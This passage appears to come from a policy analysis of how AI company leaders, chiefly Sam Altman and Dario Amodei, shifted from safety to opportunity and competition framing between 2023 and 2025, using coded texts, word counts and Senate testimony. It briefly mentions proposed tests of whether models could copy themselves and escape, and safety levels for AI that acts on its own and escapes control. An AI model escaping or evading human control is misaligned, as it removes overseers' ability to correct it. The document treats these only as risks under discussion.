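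He coded each text sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, such as the claim that technology will bring a near-perfect future ("utopian future") or that it is the main driver of progress ("progress driver"). A sentence can receive both codes. Each of these twelve codes has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes record how the author responds to concerns about AI, for example by admitting a risk, dismissing it, or proposing a remedy.

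Each code has a weight of 1 or 2. Pérez-Urbina gave 2 to the beliefs he considers central and to the most forceful replies, such as dismissing a concern. He divided the counts by the length of the text to get a rate per 1,000 words, multiplied by the weights, and added up the results into a "pro" total and an "anti" total. Two formulas turn these into scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

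In his worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six "progress driver" sentences (weight 2) and four that overvalue efficiency (weight 1). The rates are 3 and 2 per 1,000 words, so these sentences contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Pro-doctrine replies to concerns add 2, for a pro total of 10. The anti total is 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.33.

A positive adherence score means that the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. Balance is useful because very different texts can have the same adherence. Totals of 30 for the doctrine and 25 against it give an adherence of 5, as do totals of 5 and 0. But the first text has a balance of 0.45 and the second has a balance of 0, and a reader would notice that the author of the first was arguing both sides.

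### What the scores showed

The typical text was moderately techno-optimist and rather one-sided, but the authors differed widely. Amodei's November 2023 remarks at Bletchley on Anthropic's safety policy had the most negative score. *The Intelligence Age* was among the most positive. Pérez-Urbina put *Machines of Loving Grace* in a category he calls benign techno-optimism, meaning high hopes tempered by serious attention to risk and to remedies other than technology.

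Adherence rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai went from slightly negative in 2020 to strongly positive in 2025. Khosla, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, went from a neutral and very balanced post in 2017, *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons*, to a one-sidedly optimistic essay in September 2024. Because his two texts are seven years apart, the scores don't show when he changed or whether the change was gradual.

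Both of Andreessen's texts are from 2023. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, is the only one of the 14 that acknowledges no concern about AI. In it, he named as an enemy the precautionary principle, the idea that innovators should show a technology is safe before using it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against present harms. It analyses all three using the same questions about the future, social values, science and human agency. On its reading, Andreessen sees free markets and entrepreneurs as the source of progress, and regulators and sceptics as obstacles. He treats stagnation as the main harm and wants governments not to interfere.

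Andreessen is an investor and does not run an AI developer, so his manifesto is not an abundance essay in the sense used here. That makes it useful for judging influence, because officials could have found the opportunity frame there in its purest form in October 2023, eleven months before *The Intelligence Age*.

Suleyman was the only author whose adherence fell after the launch of ChatGPT. His first text in the study is "The Technology of Intelligence", a chapter from his book *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023. The second is Suleyman's *Containment for AI* (2024), an essay for *Foreign Affairs* that calls the possible benefits "astonishing" and the risks "colossal". But he was already worried when the book came out. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that month that he wanted governments to license powerful AI systems and feared that AI might escape human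 control. If Pérez-Urbina had used a chapter about containment from the same book, the study might have found no fall.

A better comparison would set the 2024 essay beside a later one by the same author. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) opens with the question of what kind of AI the world wants. By then he was running Microsoft's AI division and starting a team to build superintelligence, but his message had changed much less than his job. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports him saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

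Pérez-Urbina also reports that authors never left an admission of risk unanswered. In 13 of the 14 texts, they followed it with reassurance, such as proposing a technical fix or arguing that the benefits justified the danger. The exception is Andreessen's manifesto, the text with the least concern for safety. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern insidious because readers learn to expect that more technology will solve any problem technology causes. However, politicians and campaigners also tend to follow a problem with a solution, and the 13 texts include the most cautious one, the Amodei remarks with the most negative score. The pattern therefore can't be used to distinguish a sincere warning from a token one.

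### How far to trust the scores

With only two texts per author, the choice of texts matters a lot, and few of the pairs cover the right period. Altman's are from July and September 2024, so the study cannot show how he changed after 2023. Andreessen's are both from 2023, before the shift in official language had got far, and Taneja's are from 2018 and 2022. Of the five authors whose adherence rose, only Amodei has one text from 2023 and another from the time of the abundance essays. But his two texts also differ in genre, since Pérez-Urbina compares a talk about a safety policy at a safety summit with a personal essay about the benefits of AI. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that differences between two texts by the same author may come from the audience, venue or purpose rather than a change of conviction.

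The weights are also better suited to finding excessive faith in technology than to measuring the safety frame, because a laboratory head who wrote at length about technical safety research would score as an optimist. Suppose an executive writes one sentence admitting that a model could help somebody make a toxin and another proposing a technical filter. The admission adds 1 to the anti total and the filter adds 2 to the pro total, so the pair counts as techno-optimist. If the second sentence proposed a law instead, both would add to the anti total, bringing it to 3.

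Pérez-Urbina is the sole author and reports no second coder or measure of agreement. He answers the charge of bias by publishing his codes and weights. Others can therefore check his method, but this does not show that another reader would have coded the sentences the same way. Readers disagreed about at least one of his texts. He scored Pichai's 2020 op-ed as slightly opposed to the doctrine, but the technology site TNW had described it as a "preemptive strike" in an article headlined *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020).

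In their study of the news, Ryazanov and colleagues had two people independently label 400 sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after it. The two agreed more than 75 per cent of the time. One coder found that the share of sentences presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5 per cent. The share clearly rose, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Pérez-Urbina's scores come with no comparable check on how much they depend on the coder.

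He also tries to explain the rise in techno-optimism after ChatGPT, but his evidence is thin. He notes, for example, that four of the five texts with the strongest quasi-religious faith in technology appeared after ChatGPT's launch. Ten of the 14 texts appeared after it, however, so five picked at random would include 3.6 from that period on average. All five of the texts that most favoured quick technological fixes also appeared after the launch, which would happen by chance about one time in eight.

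Pérez-Urbina's treatment of the pause letter is weaker still. Eighteen of the 19 people on his original list did not sign it (Musk did), and he takes this as a sign that they had broken with the safety talk of early 2023. But several of them, including Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction statement two months later, so they evidently objected to a pause, or to that letter, and not to talk of danger. Pichai signed neither document, but in an interview around the time of the letter he compared AI with climate change and said that "you can't unilaterally get safety in A.I." The Fortune (2023) columnist who quoted him found him too hopeful about the world's ability to cooperate, which is a fair criticism, but Pichai was still talking about safety.

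Pérez-Urbina's study is some evidence that several executives wrote more optimistically over time, and good evidence that they didn't all sound alike. It doesn't show whether the texts influenced governments or anyone else, and he doesn't claim that they did. He writes that measuring their effects would take surveys or experiments with readers, including policymakers.

### OpenAI's own publications

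If Altman's essays reflected a general loss of interest in safety at his company, the company's website should show it. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's site, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, along with research papers. They counted words for 75 concepts, grouping variants such as "safe" and "safety". These are their annual counts for three concepts on the website:

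| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| benefit humanity | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 |

Talk of safety rose sixfold in 2023 and then nearly doubled in 2024, the year Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. The 2025 figures cover only about seven months. At the same pace, the full year would reach roughly 550 uses of the safety words and 340 of "risk", somewhat fewer than in 2024 but far more than in 2022.

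These are raw counts, so some of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more or longer articles. OpenAI tagged two news articles "Safety" in 2022, 13 in 2023 and ten in 2024, which suggests that the further rise in 2024 did not come from more posts about safety. The counts also leave out most of the opportunity frame, because the published table has no row for growth, prosperity or abundance, so optimistic language could have risen just as fast.

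The bigger reason the figures can coexist with cheerful essays is that "safety" changed its meaning. The earlier articles used it in phrases about research problems. By 2023 and 2024 OpenAI was writing about safety committees and safety risks, and by mid-2025 about safety checks and safety testing. Wilfley and colleagues read this as the vocabulary of compliance and evaluation. A company that releases more products has more tests to describe, whatever its chief executive thinks about the risk of extinction. A sentence reporting that a model passed its safety tests contains the word "safety" but can reassure the reader.

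Altman was also writing for different readers. OpenAI's articles have to satisfy customers, regulators and researchers who want to know how a particular model behaves. In his personal essays he could write about the next decade for the general public, who didn't expect test results. The tone of the essays and the articles can change in opposite directions without either being insincere, although critics may reasonably suspect that a company finds it convenient to confine its doubts to technical articles.

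Wilfley and her colleagues collected only what OpenAI had published on its own site or as research papers. A count of OpenAI's words based on their collection therefore includes *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), one of Altman's main texts from the year of the warnings. It excludes his personal blog, and with it the abundance essays that followed, such as *The Intelligence Age*.

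## Sam Altman's texts compared: 2023 against 2024 and 2025

Of the company leaders, Sam Altman is the easiest to compare across the two periods, because he wrote essays about the future of AI and testified to the US Senate in both. The comparison is imperfect because his two 2023 essays appeared on OpenAI's website and the three later ones on his personal blog.

The table applies the five questions to seven texts. For the Senate hearings, it covers only Altman's written statements, because he went further in his spoken answers. The last column gives the rough share of words on risk, counted the same way as for Pichai.

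| Text | Harm | Severity | Request to governments | Rival | Share on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | Misuse, accidents, job losses, an unsafe race, superintelligence with the wrong goals | "Existential" | Keep watch on the largest training runs | An "autocratic regime", no country named | About two-thirds |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Loss of control of superintelligence, implied | "Existential" | An international inspectorate, perhaps a cap on yearly progress | None | About 80 per cent |
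| *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Scarce computing power, war over it, AI only for the rich, disrupted jobs | "High-stakes", nothing catastrophic except war | None | None | About 15 per cent |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | Surveillance by authoritarian governments, inequality, workers losing out to capital | Loss of autonomy | Nothing specific, perhaps "early intervention" for workers | Authoritarian governments, none named | Just under 20 per cent |
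| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Misaligned AI, loss of whole classes of jobs, concentrated power | "Some things will go really wrong" | Nothing specific | None | About 15 per cent |
| Written testimony, May 2023 | Disinformation, cyber attacks, weapons, harm to children, job losses | Could destabilise national security | Consider licensing or registration of the most capable models | None, but the US should keep its lead | Well over half |
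| Written testimony, May 2025 | "New risk areas", none named | Good outweighs bad "by orders of magnitude" | Nothing on regulation | An "authoritarian" version of AI | Under 10 per cent |

Altman devoted most of each 2023 text to risk, but less than a fifth of each text from 2024 and 2025. In the later texts, he no longer called the risk existential or asked for rules. He was already optimistic in 2023.

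### Abundance and danger in the 2023 essays

In the second paragraph of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help scientists make discoveries. Two paragraphs later he warned of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. He concluded that the possible benefits were too great for society to stop developing AGI forever, so developers and society had to "get it right".

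Altman planned to release a series of gradually more powerful systems, so that people could learn from the mistakes of each one while the stakes were low and governments would have time to write rules. He saw the alternative as building something very powerful in one step, with a single chance to make it safe. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if releasing models began to do more harm than good, for example by helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race. He admitted that some people thought the dangers of AGI were fictitious, but said that the company would operate "as if these risks are existential".

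Most of his February proposals were for companies. He said developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and might one day need a review before training one. The most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. He also pointed to OpenAI's structure, in which a non-profit controlled the business and investors' returns were capped. His only request of governments was that they know about training runs above a certain size.

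Three months later, Altman asked for much more in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI published it on 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement. The three thought that within ten years AI systems might outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations, so the world would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect AI systems, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could deploy their models. Companies could begin to follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them before an international body existed.

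Altman and his colleagues wanted no licences or audits for models below a high capability threshold, and they considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. Even the strictest regime Altman proposed in writing would have exempted the products OpenAI was selling at the time.

Some readers doubted Altman's sincerity from the start, before the abundance essays, and suspected that he would put off the difficult part of his promises. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared his February essay to an imaginary statement in which the oil company ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

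### Two paragraphs out of twenty

*The Intelligence Age* has 20 paragraphs, and Altman names a harm in two of them. In one, he warns that if the world doesn't build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. In the other, he expects a significant change in labour markets, "good and bad", but thinks most jobs will change slowly and people will always find things to do. In a third paragraph, he mentions risks without naming any. He uses the word "prosperity" six times and never uses "safety".

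The paragraph count alone exaggerates the contrast with 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman named a harm in about six of 28 paragraphs, roughly a fifth, compared with a tenth in *The Intelligence Age*. Much of the earlier essay was about what to do, including audits, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and standards for stopping a training run. He left these out in 2024, along with extinction, AI that escapes human control, deliberate misuse and any role for governments.

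The harms he kept also have a different remedy. War over scarce computing power is a danger of having too little AI, and the way to avoid it is to build more chips and power stations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI* treated the shortage as an obstacle to widespread use of AI. An analyst who only counted mentions of harm would assign Altman's sentence about war to the safety frame, although it belongs to the opportunity frame.

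Altman's forecasts changed less than the conclusions he drew from them. In May 2023 he thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and he used this to argue for international inspections. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days". *Sam Atlman の予測(2024-09-23)* (2024), a Japanese blog post that reprints his essay, takes this to mean 5,000 days, or about 14 years. Even if it took that long, superintelligence could arrive within the working lives of most of his readers, but he now used the forecast to argue for abundant energy and cheap computing.

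### The two essays of 2025

Altman (2025) posted *Three Observations* at 21:05 UTC on 9 February, the night before the Paris summit opened.

Altman's observations are about economics. The first is that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In base 10, a model that used 1,000 units of resources would have an intelligence of 3, one that used 10,000 would have 4, and one that used 100,000 would have 5. Each one-point gain takes ten times the resources of the one before, which seems to be a reason to stop adding more.

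In his third observation, Altman claims that the value to society of each equal gain in intelligence is "super-exponential". If that value also grew tenfold with every step, it would only keep pace with the cost. Because he thinks it grows faster, each step would eventually return more for the money than the one before, and he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to end soon. His second observation is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that people use far more of it as it gets cheaper. This case for continued investment is aimed mainly at investors, but a government that wanted data centres could use it too.

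Altman discussed risk near the end of his February 2025 essay. He expected some decisions about AGI safety to be unpopular, but he wanted to move towards "individual empowerment", partly by publishing more models for anyone to download and modify. He thought the likely alternative was authoritarian governments using AI to watch and control their populations. He also worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and raised the idea of giving everybody on Earth a budget of computing power. In 2023 he had presented users' freedom as something to allow within limits set by society, but he now treated safety and freedom as goals that people would have to trade off against each other.

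In *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June, Altman returned to alignment. He proposed two steps towards a good future, first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country would control too much of it. He also warned that a small misalignment could do great damage when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

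Altman presented alignment as a milder problem in his June 2025 essay than he had in February 2023, when he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could cause "grievous harm to the world". His example of misalignment in 2025 was social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling but bad at serving what they want in the long run. He did not ask governments to require anyone to solve the problem.

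Even so, the order of the three later essays counts somewhat against the idea that Altman and the US government moved in step. In September 2024 he named neither misalignment nor authoritarian surveillance. He raised surveillance in February 2025 and misalignment in June, the month the Department of Commerce removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

### The Senate in 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing on 16 May 2023, shows that Altman's proposals went further when he answered questions than in his cautious written testimony. In that text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation "essential" and said that the US government should consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He suggested that many kinds of experts should help write and update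 the safety standards, and that countries should cooperate on them. The written testimony did not ask for a new agency or mention extinction, and the gravest danger it described was a model that could destabilise public safety and national security.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, brought up the agency. He compared AI with nuclear power stations, which require a licence to build in the United States, and asked whether a body more nimble than Congress should oversee AI companies. Altman said that OpenAI would be enthusiastic, and agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away.

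Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness to name two or three reforms, as if "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Second, he proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent experts to check that models met the standards. The proposal people remember from the hearing was spoken, and Altman made it after a senator had suggested its main part.

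Altman still went further than he had to. He could have taken the position of Christina Montgomery, who represented IBM at the same hearing and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though Graham treated her rather roughly for it. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman repeated the exemption for weaker models in several answers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach of AGI, which might "take a long time", and not for what models could already do. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be, Altman said that the amount of computing power used in training would be the easiest measure. He would prefer, however, to set the line by what a model could do, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour or helping to create new biological agents.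 He did not want licensing to hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects.

Altman was more guarded about the worst case. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal guessed that Altman had been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied at length about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and did not elaborate. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, so his restraint before senators in 2025 is poor evidence that he had stopped worrying.

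### The Senate in 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee under Senator Ted Cruz. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race" and had a different purpose from the earlier Judiciary subcommittee hearing, "Rules for Artificial Intelligence".

Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. He devoted one short paragraph to safety, saying that AGI would create new risks and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. He then argued that American-led AI, built on democratic values, had to prevail over authoritarian AI. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, describing the Stargate Project, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres that he had announced with Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank. He offered to help other countries build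 data centres if they invested in Stargate in return. He did not mention licences, a new agency or any other regulation.

In his spoken answers, Altman said that requiring government approval before the release of AI models would be "disastrous". This appears to contradict a proposal that he had merely dropped from his written statements.

Altman's framing of AI as a competition was less new. In his 2023 opening statement, he had told senators that powerful AI must reflect democratic values and that American leadership was therefore critical. He made this point in a single sentence near the end, after the passage on licensing, whereas in 2025 he organised his case around it.

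Altman's claims about benefits also widened in scope. In 2023 he thought that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". In 2025 he applied much the same judgement to AGI, which nobody had yet built. The earlier claim was about products that people could inspect, so he could make it and still think that later systems would be far more dangerous.

Altman took much of his 2025 testimony from his essays. He repeated the definition of AGI and the claim about the logarithm of resources word for word from *Three Observations*. He told the senators about "the Intelligence Age", when everyone's life could be better than anyone's is today. Altman was quoting himself, so the testimony doesn't show that others had adopted his ideas, but it does show that the essays' main arguments reached a Senate committee within three months of *Three Observations*. The senators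 had already chosen to hold a hearing about winning a race, so they didn't need him to suggest that frame. He left out some of the less convenient parts of *Three Observations*, including the threat to the balance between capital and labour.

### An article from before the election

Altman's talk of an American-led AI began before Trump's victory in November 2024. He had already used the competition frame that July in a *Washington Post* article, "Who will control the future of AI?", published over three months before the election and two months before *The Intelligence Age*.

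Altman seems to have chosen his framing in 2024 partly to suit his audience. In a Washington newspaper, he wrote about which countries would control AI. Two months later, on his own blog, he named no rival and wrote about tutors, medicine and the end of scarcity. He combined both framings for the Senate in May 2025. His language therefore changed before American official language did, but after the French commission's March 2024 report had set out both framings.

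### Whether he reversed himself

The simplest explanation is self-interest. OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion when *The Intelligence Age* appeared. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman had written it to help close the funding round, to soften the backlash that would follow, or just because he had some free time. By May 2025 the company depended on an enormous building programme that it had launched beside a president who disliked AI regulation, so Altman had good reason to talk about infrastructure and avoid mentioning licences.

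However, self-interest can explain almost anything he might have said. Critics of his 2023 proposal could argue that licences would have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, and in Paris Vance made a similar point about incumbents. If both asking for licences and opposing them served the company, the motive alone doesn't explain why he switched. OpenAI may plausibly have needed protection and public trust in 2023 and speed in 2025, but nothing in the essays or testimonies confirms this. The political explanation also fits the dates poorly, since he began framing AI as a competition before anyone knew who would win the election. It also isn't obvious what he gained by putting alignment first on his list in June 2025.

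Another possibility, supported by good evidence, is that Altman's views hardly changed and he just gave more space to one side of them. In January 2023 he described both an extremely good outcome and "lights out for all of us", and *Planning for AGI and beyond* contains most of the promises of the later essays in shorter form. He also told Blumenthal that GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs and that the new jobs would be much better, which is close to what he wrote about work in 2024 and 2025. He was already writing in the style of these essays in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when he said on his blog that abundant, cheap energy from the fusion company Helion would raise the quality of life for everybody.

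Altman's shift on licensing is hard to explain if his views stayed the same. In 2023 he told Hirono that licences would be needed as the world approached AGI, and by 2025 he expected AGI within four years. By his own reasoning, the time for licences was getting close. His defenders might reconcile the two positions by saying that he had only ever wanted licences for future systems, and that the approval he called disastrous would have covered ordinary products. But in that case he should have been asking for licences for those future systems more urgently, or at least explaining to the senators which models still needed approval.

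Altman may instead have changed his mind about what regulation would achieve. He could still believe that AI is dangerous but have decided that a licensing agency would be slow or would hand the lead to an authoritarian state. He came closest to saying so in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that many at OpenAI expected to give people more control over the technology than in the past. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, he repeated his belief that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe. By then more than 300 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and he may have found the harms manageable.

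But Altman already believed in gradual release in 2023. He defended it to Senator Chris Coons at the same hearing where he asked for a licensing agency, so that belief can't by itself have turned him against one. Someone who had really changed their judgement would normally give a reason, such as a failed law or a danger that proved smaller than they feared. Altman gives no such reason in the three later essays or his written testimony of 2025, and doesn't mention in them that he ever proposed licences.

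The evidence that Altman reversed himself is therefore stronger for his policy positions than for his beliefs. In 2023 he supported requiring government permission for the most capable models, and in 2025 he spoke against government permission. The two positions are consistent only if the later remark is read narrowly. It is much harder to tell whether he had become less afraid, because he avoided describing his worst fear to senators even shortly before he signed a warning about extinction.

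## Dario Amodei's texts compared: 2023 against 2024 and 2025

Dario Amodei's path differed from Altman's, although he too signed the extinction statement in 2023 and published an abundance essay in 2024. He kept warning governments about catastrophic misuse of AI after the essay appeared, and the essay itself contains a plan for keeping autocracies behind in AI.

The table compares five texts on the same five questions. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) is his statement to a Senate subcommittee in July, and *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is his talk at Bletchley in November. *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024 and *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The last text is the statement Anthropic published after the Paris summit. The risk figures are again rough.

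| Text | Harm | Severity | Request to governments | Rival | Share on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, July 2023 | Biological and other weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | "Extraordinarily grave" within three years, perhaps existential later | Mandatory safety tests, a secure chip supply chain, money for research on testing | "Adversaries", no country named | Over 80 per cent |
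| Bletchley remarks, November 2023 | Biological and other weapons, AI that escapes human control | "Catastrophic" | Testing and auditing regimes that build on company policies | None | Nearly all |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Propaganda and surveillance by autocracies, unequal access, people with no economic role | AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" | A coalition of democracies to take the lead, help for poor countries | Autocracies, including China | 10 to 15 per cent |
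| DeepSeek essay, January 2025 | Chinese military dominance | A commanding Chinese lead in everything | Enforce and tighten export controls on chips | China | About 40 per cent, all on chips and China |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Authoritarian military dominance, weapons, loss of control, upheaval at work | "Catastrophic" misuse | Enforce openness about safety plans, measure risks, govern the chip supply chain | "Authoritarian countries", none named | About two-thirds |

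The Bletchley remarks and the Paris statement are the fairest pair to compare, because both give Anthropic's position on a summit in the same series. In both, the most serious dangers are AI that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. The Paris statement adds a call for democracies to stay ahead, and puts it first. Comparing the Bletchley remarks with *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Pérez-Urbina did for his scores, makes the change look much larger.

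### Tests and safety levels in 2023

Amodei told the senators that he would spend most of his testimony on risks, which he grouped by when they might arise. Bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation were already problems or soon would be. In two to three years, criminals or terrorists might use AI for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Later, a powerful AI without safeguards might threaten all of humanity. He said he had signed the extinction statement and called such dangers "at least potentially real", but he thought they were too abstract to legislate for directly and wanted governments to practise on the nearer-term risks.

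Amodei's warning about biology came from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They asked whether AI models could supply the specialised steps of a biological attack that are not on Google or in textbooks. The models supplied some of them, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that models might supply them all within two or three years. He offered senators a private briefing but gave few details in public, so outsiders could not verify the trend.

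Amodei wanted new models to have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do. He said the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, could oversee the testing. He conceded that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" but said this might be necessary. In his written testimony two months earlier, Altman had asked the government only to consider licensing or registration.

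Amodei's 2023 text already contained the ideas of the later essays in brief. He said in one sentence that AI could speed up cancer treatment and make energy cheaper, and in the next that an America that gave up AI would be handing its power to adversaries. His first recommendation was to secure the supply chain, from chip-making machines to the finished models on company servers. He wanted a national lead partly because it would allow time for caution, explaining that a secure supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

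At Bletchley, Amodei described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, which sorts models into AI safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. At each level, Anthropic promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will not release that model or train a more powerful one until specified safeguards are in place. He put the models of the day at level 2. A model reaches level 3 when it would give practical help to somebody planning a catastrophic attack. The released version must then never give that help, even when experts try to extract it. Level 4 adds the danger of AI that acts on its own and escapes control.

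Amodei presented the policy as a prototype for regulation and said it could not replace regulation. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of several companies' policies into testing and auditing regimes. He named no rival country, perhaps out of tact, since China had sent a delegation.

### The argument of *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei began the essay by denying that he was a pessimist. He wrote that he concentrates on risks because they are the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future, and that most people underestimate both the benefits and the dangers of AI. The rest of the essay sketches what the world could look like "if everything goes right".

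Amodei gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. First, market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas what people do now can greatly change the risks. Second, an AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist. Third, he disliked company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, writing about radical futures often sounds like science fiction, so readers don't take it seriously. He wrote about the benefits anyway because he thought people need something to fight for as well as a plan for dealing with problems. He called fear one motive but added that "we need hope as well".

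The first of these reasons makes it harder to use the essay to argue for lighter regulation of AI, because if the benefits are coming anyway, governments have little need to hurry them along. Elsewhere Amodei sounded closer to the opportunity frame. He blamed regulation or misplaced fear for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight, and thought regulators should arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine. But these complaints were about other technologies, and he asked for neither fewer rules on AI nor safety tests in the essay.

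Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

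Amodei did not expect extra intelligence to speed everything up equally. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. For each field, he asked how much intelligence helps and what else limits progress, such as missing data, slow experiments, laws or the limits of physics.

His best-known prediction comes from applying this question to biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR. Scientists had known about the underlying bacterial mechanism since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes, which suggested to him that a lack of ingenuity had delayed them. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years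 of progress. He doubted that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others. His hopes of eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years assume this tenfold rate.

Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speedup, which he called a guess, also depends on his belief that everything else in biology mostly follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries accounted for exactly half of all progress and became ten times as frequent while everything else stayed at its old pace, biology would speed up by a factor of only 5.5 (half of ten plus half of one).

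Amodei was less confident about how societies would change than about laboratory science. He thought perhaps half of the new health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, and described annual growth of 20 per cent in the developing world as a "dream scenario". He expected people to stay useful at work for a while, because they would do the part of each job that AI could not. In the long run, he thought the present economic system would stop making sense, and he admitted he had no clear idea what should replace it.

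### The entente

Amodei thought AI would by its nature favour health, but he saw "no strong reason" to believe it would favour democracy and peace in the same way. AI can serve both sides in a conflict, and it gives autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He wrote that people would have to fight for AI to favour democracy if they wanted that outcome.

Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority (the stick). It would also offer a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the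 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer. With luck, he wrote, the world might get an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The plan presents the competition frame in full within an abundance essay. It takes up only a few paragraphs, but much of the hope in the rest of the essay depends on it. Amodei thought AI might favour democracy everywhere, for instance by breaking through censorship, provided that democracies controlled the most powerful systems.

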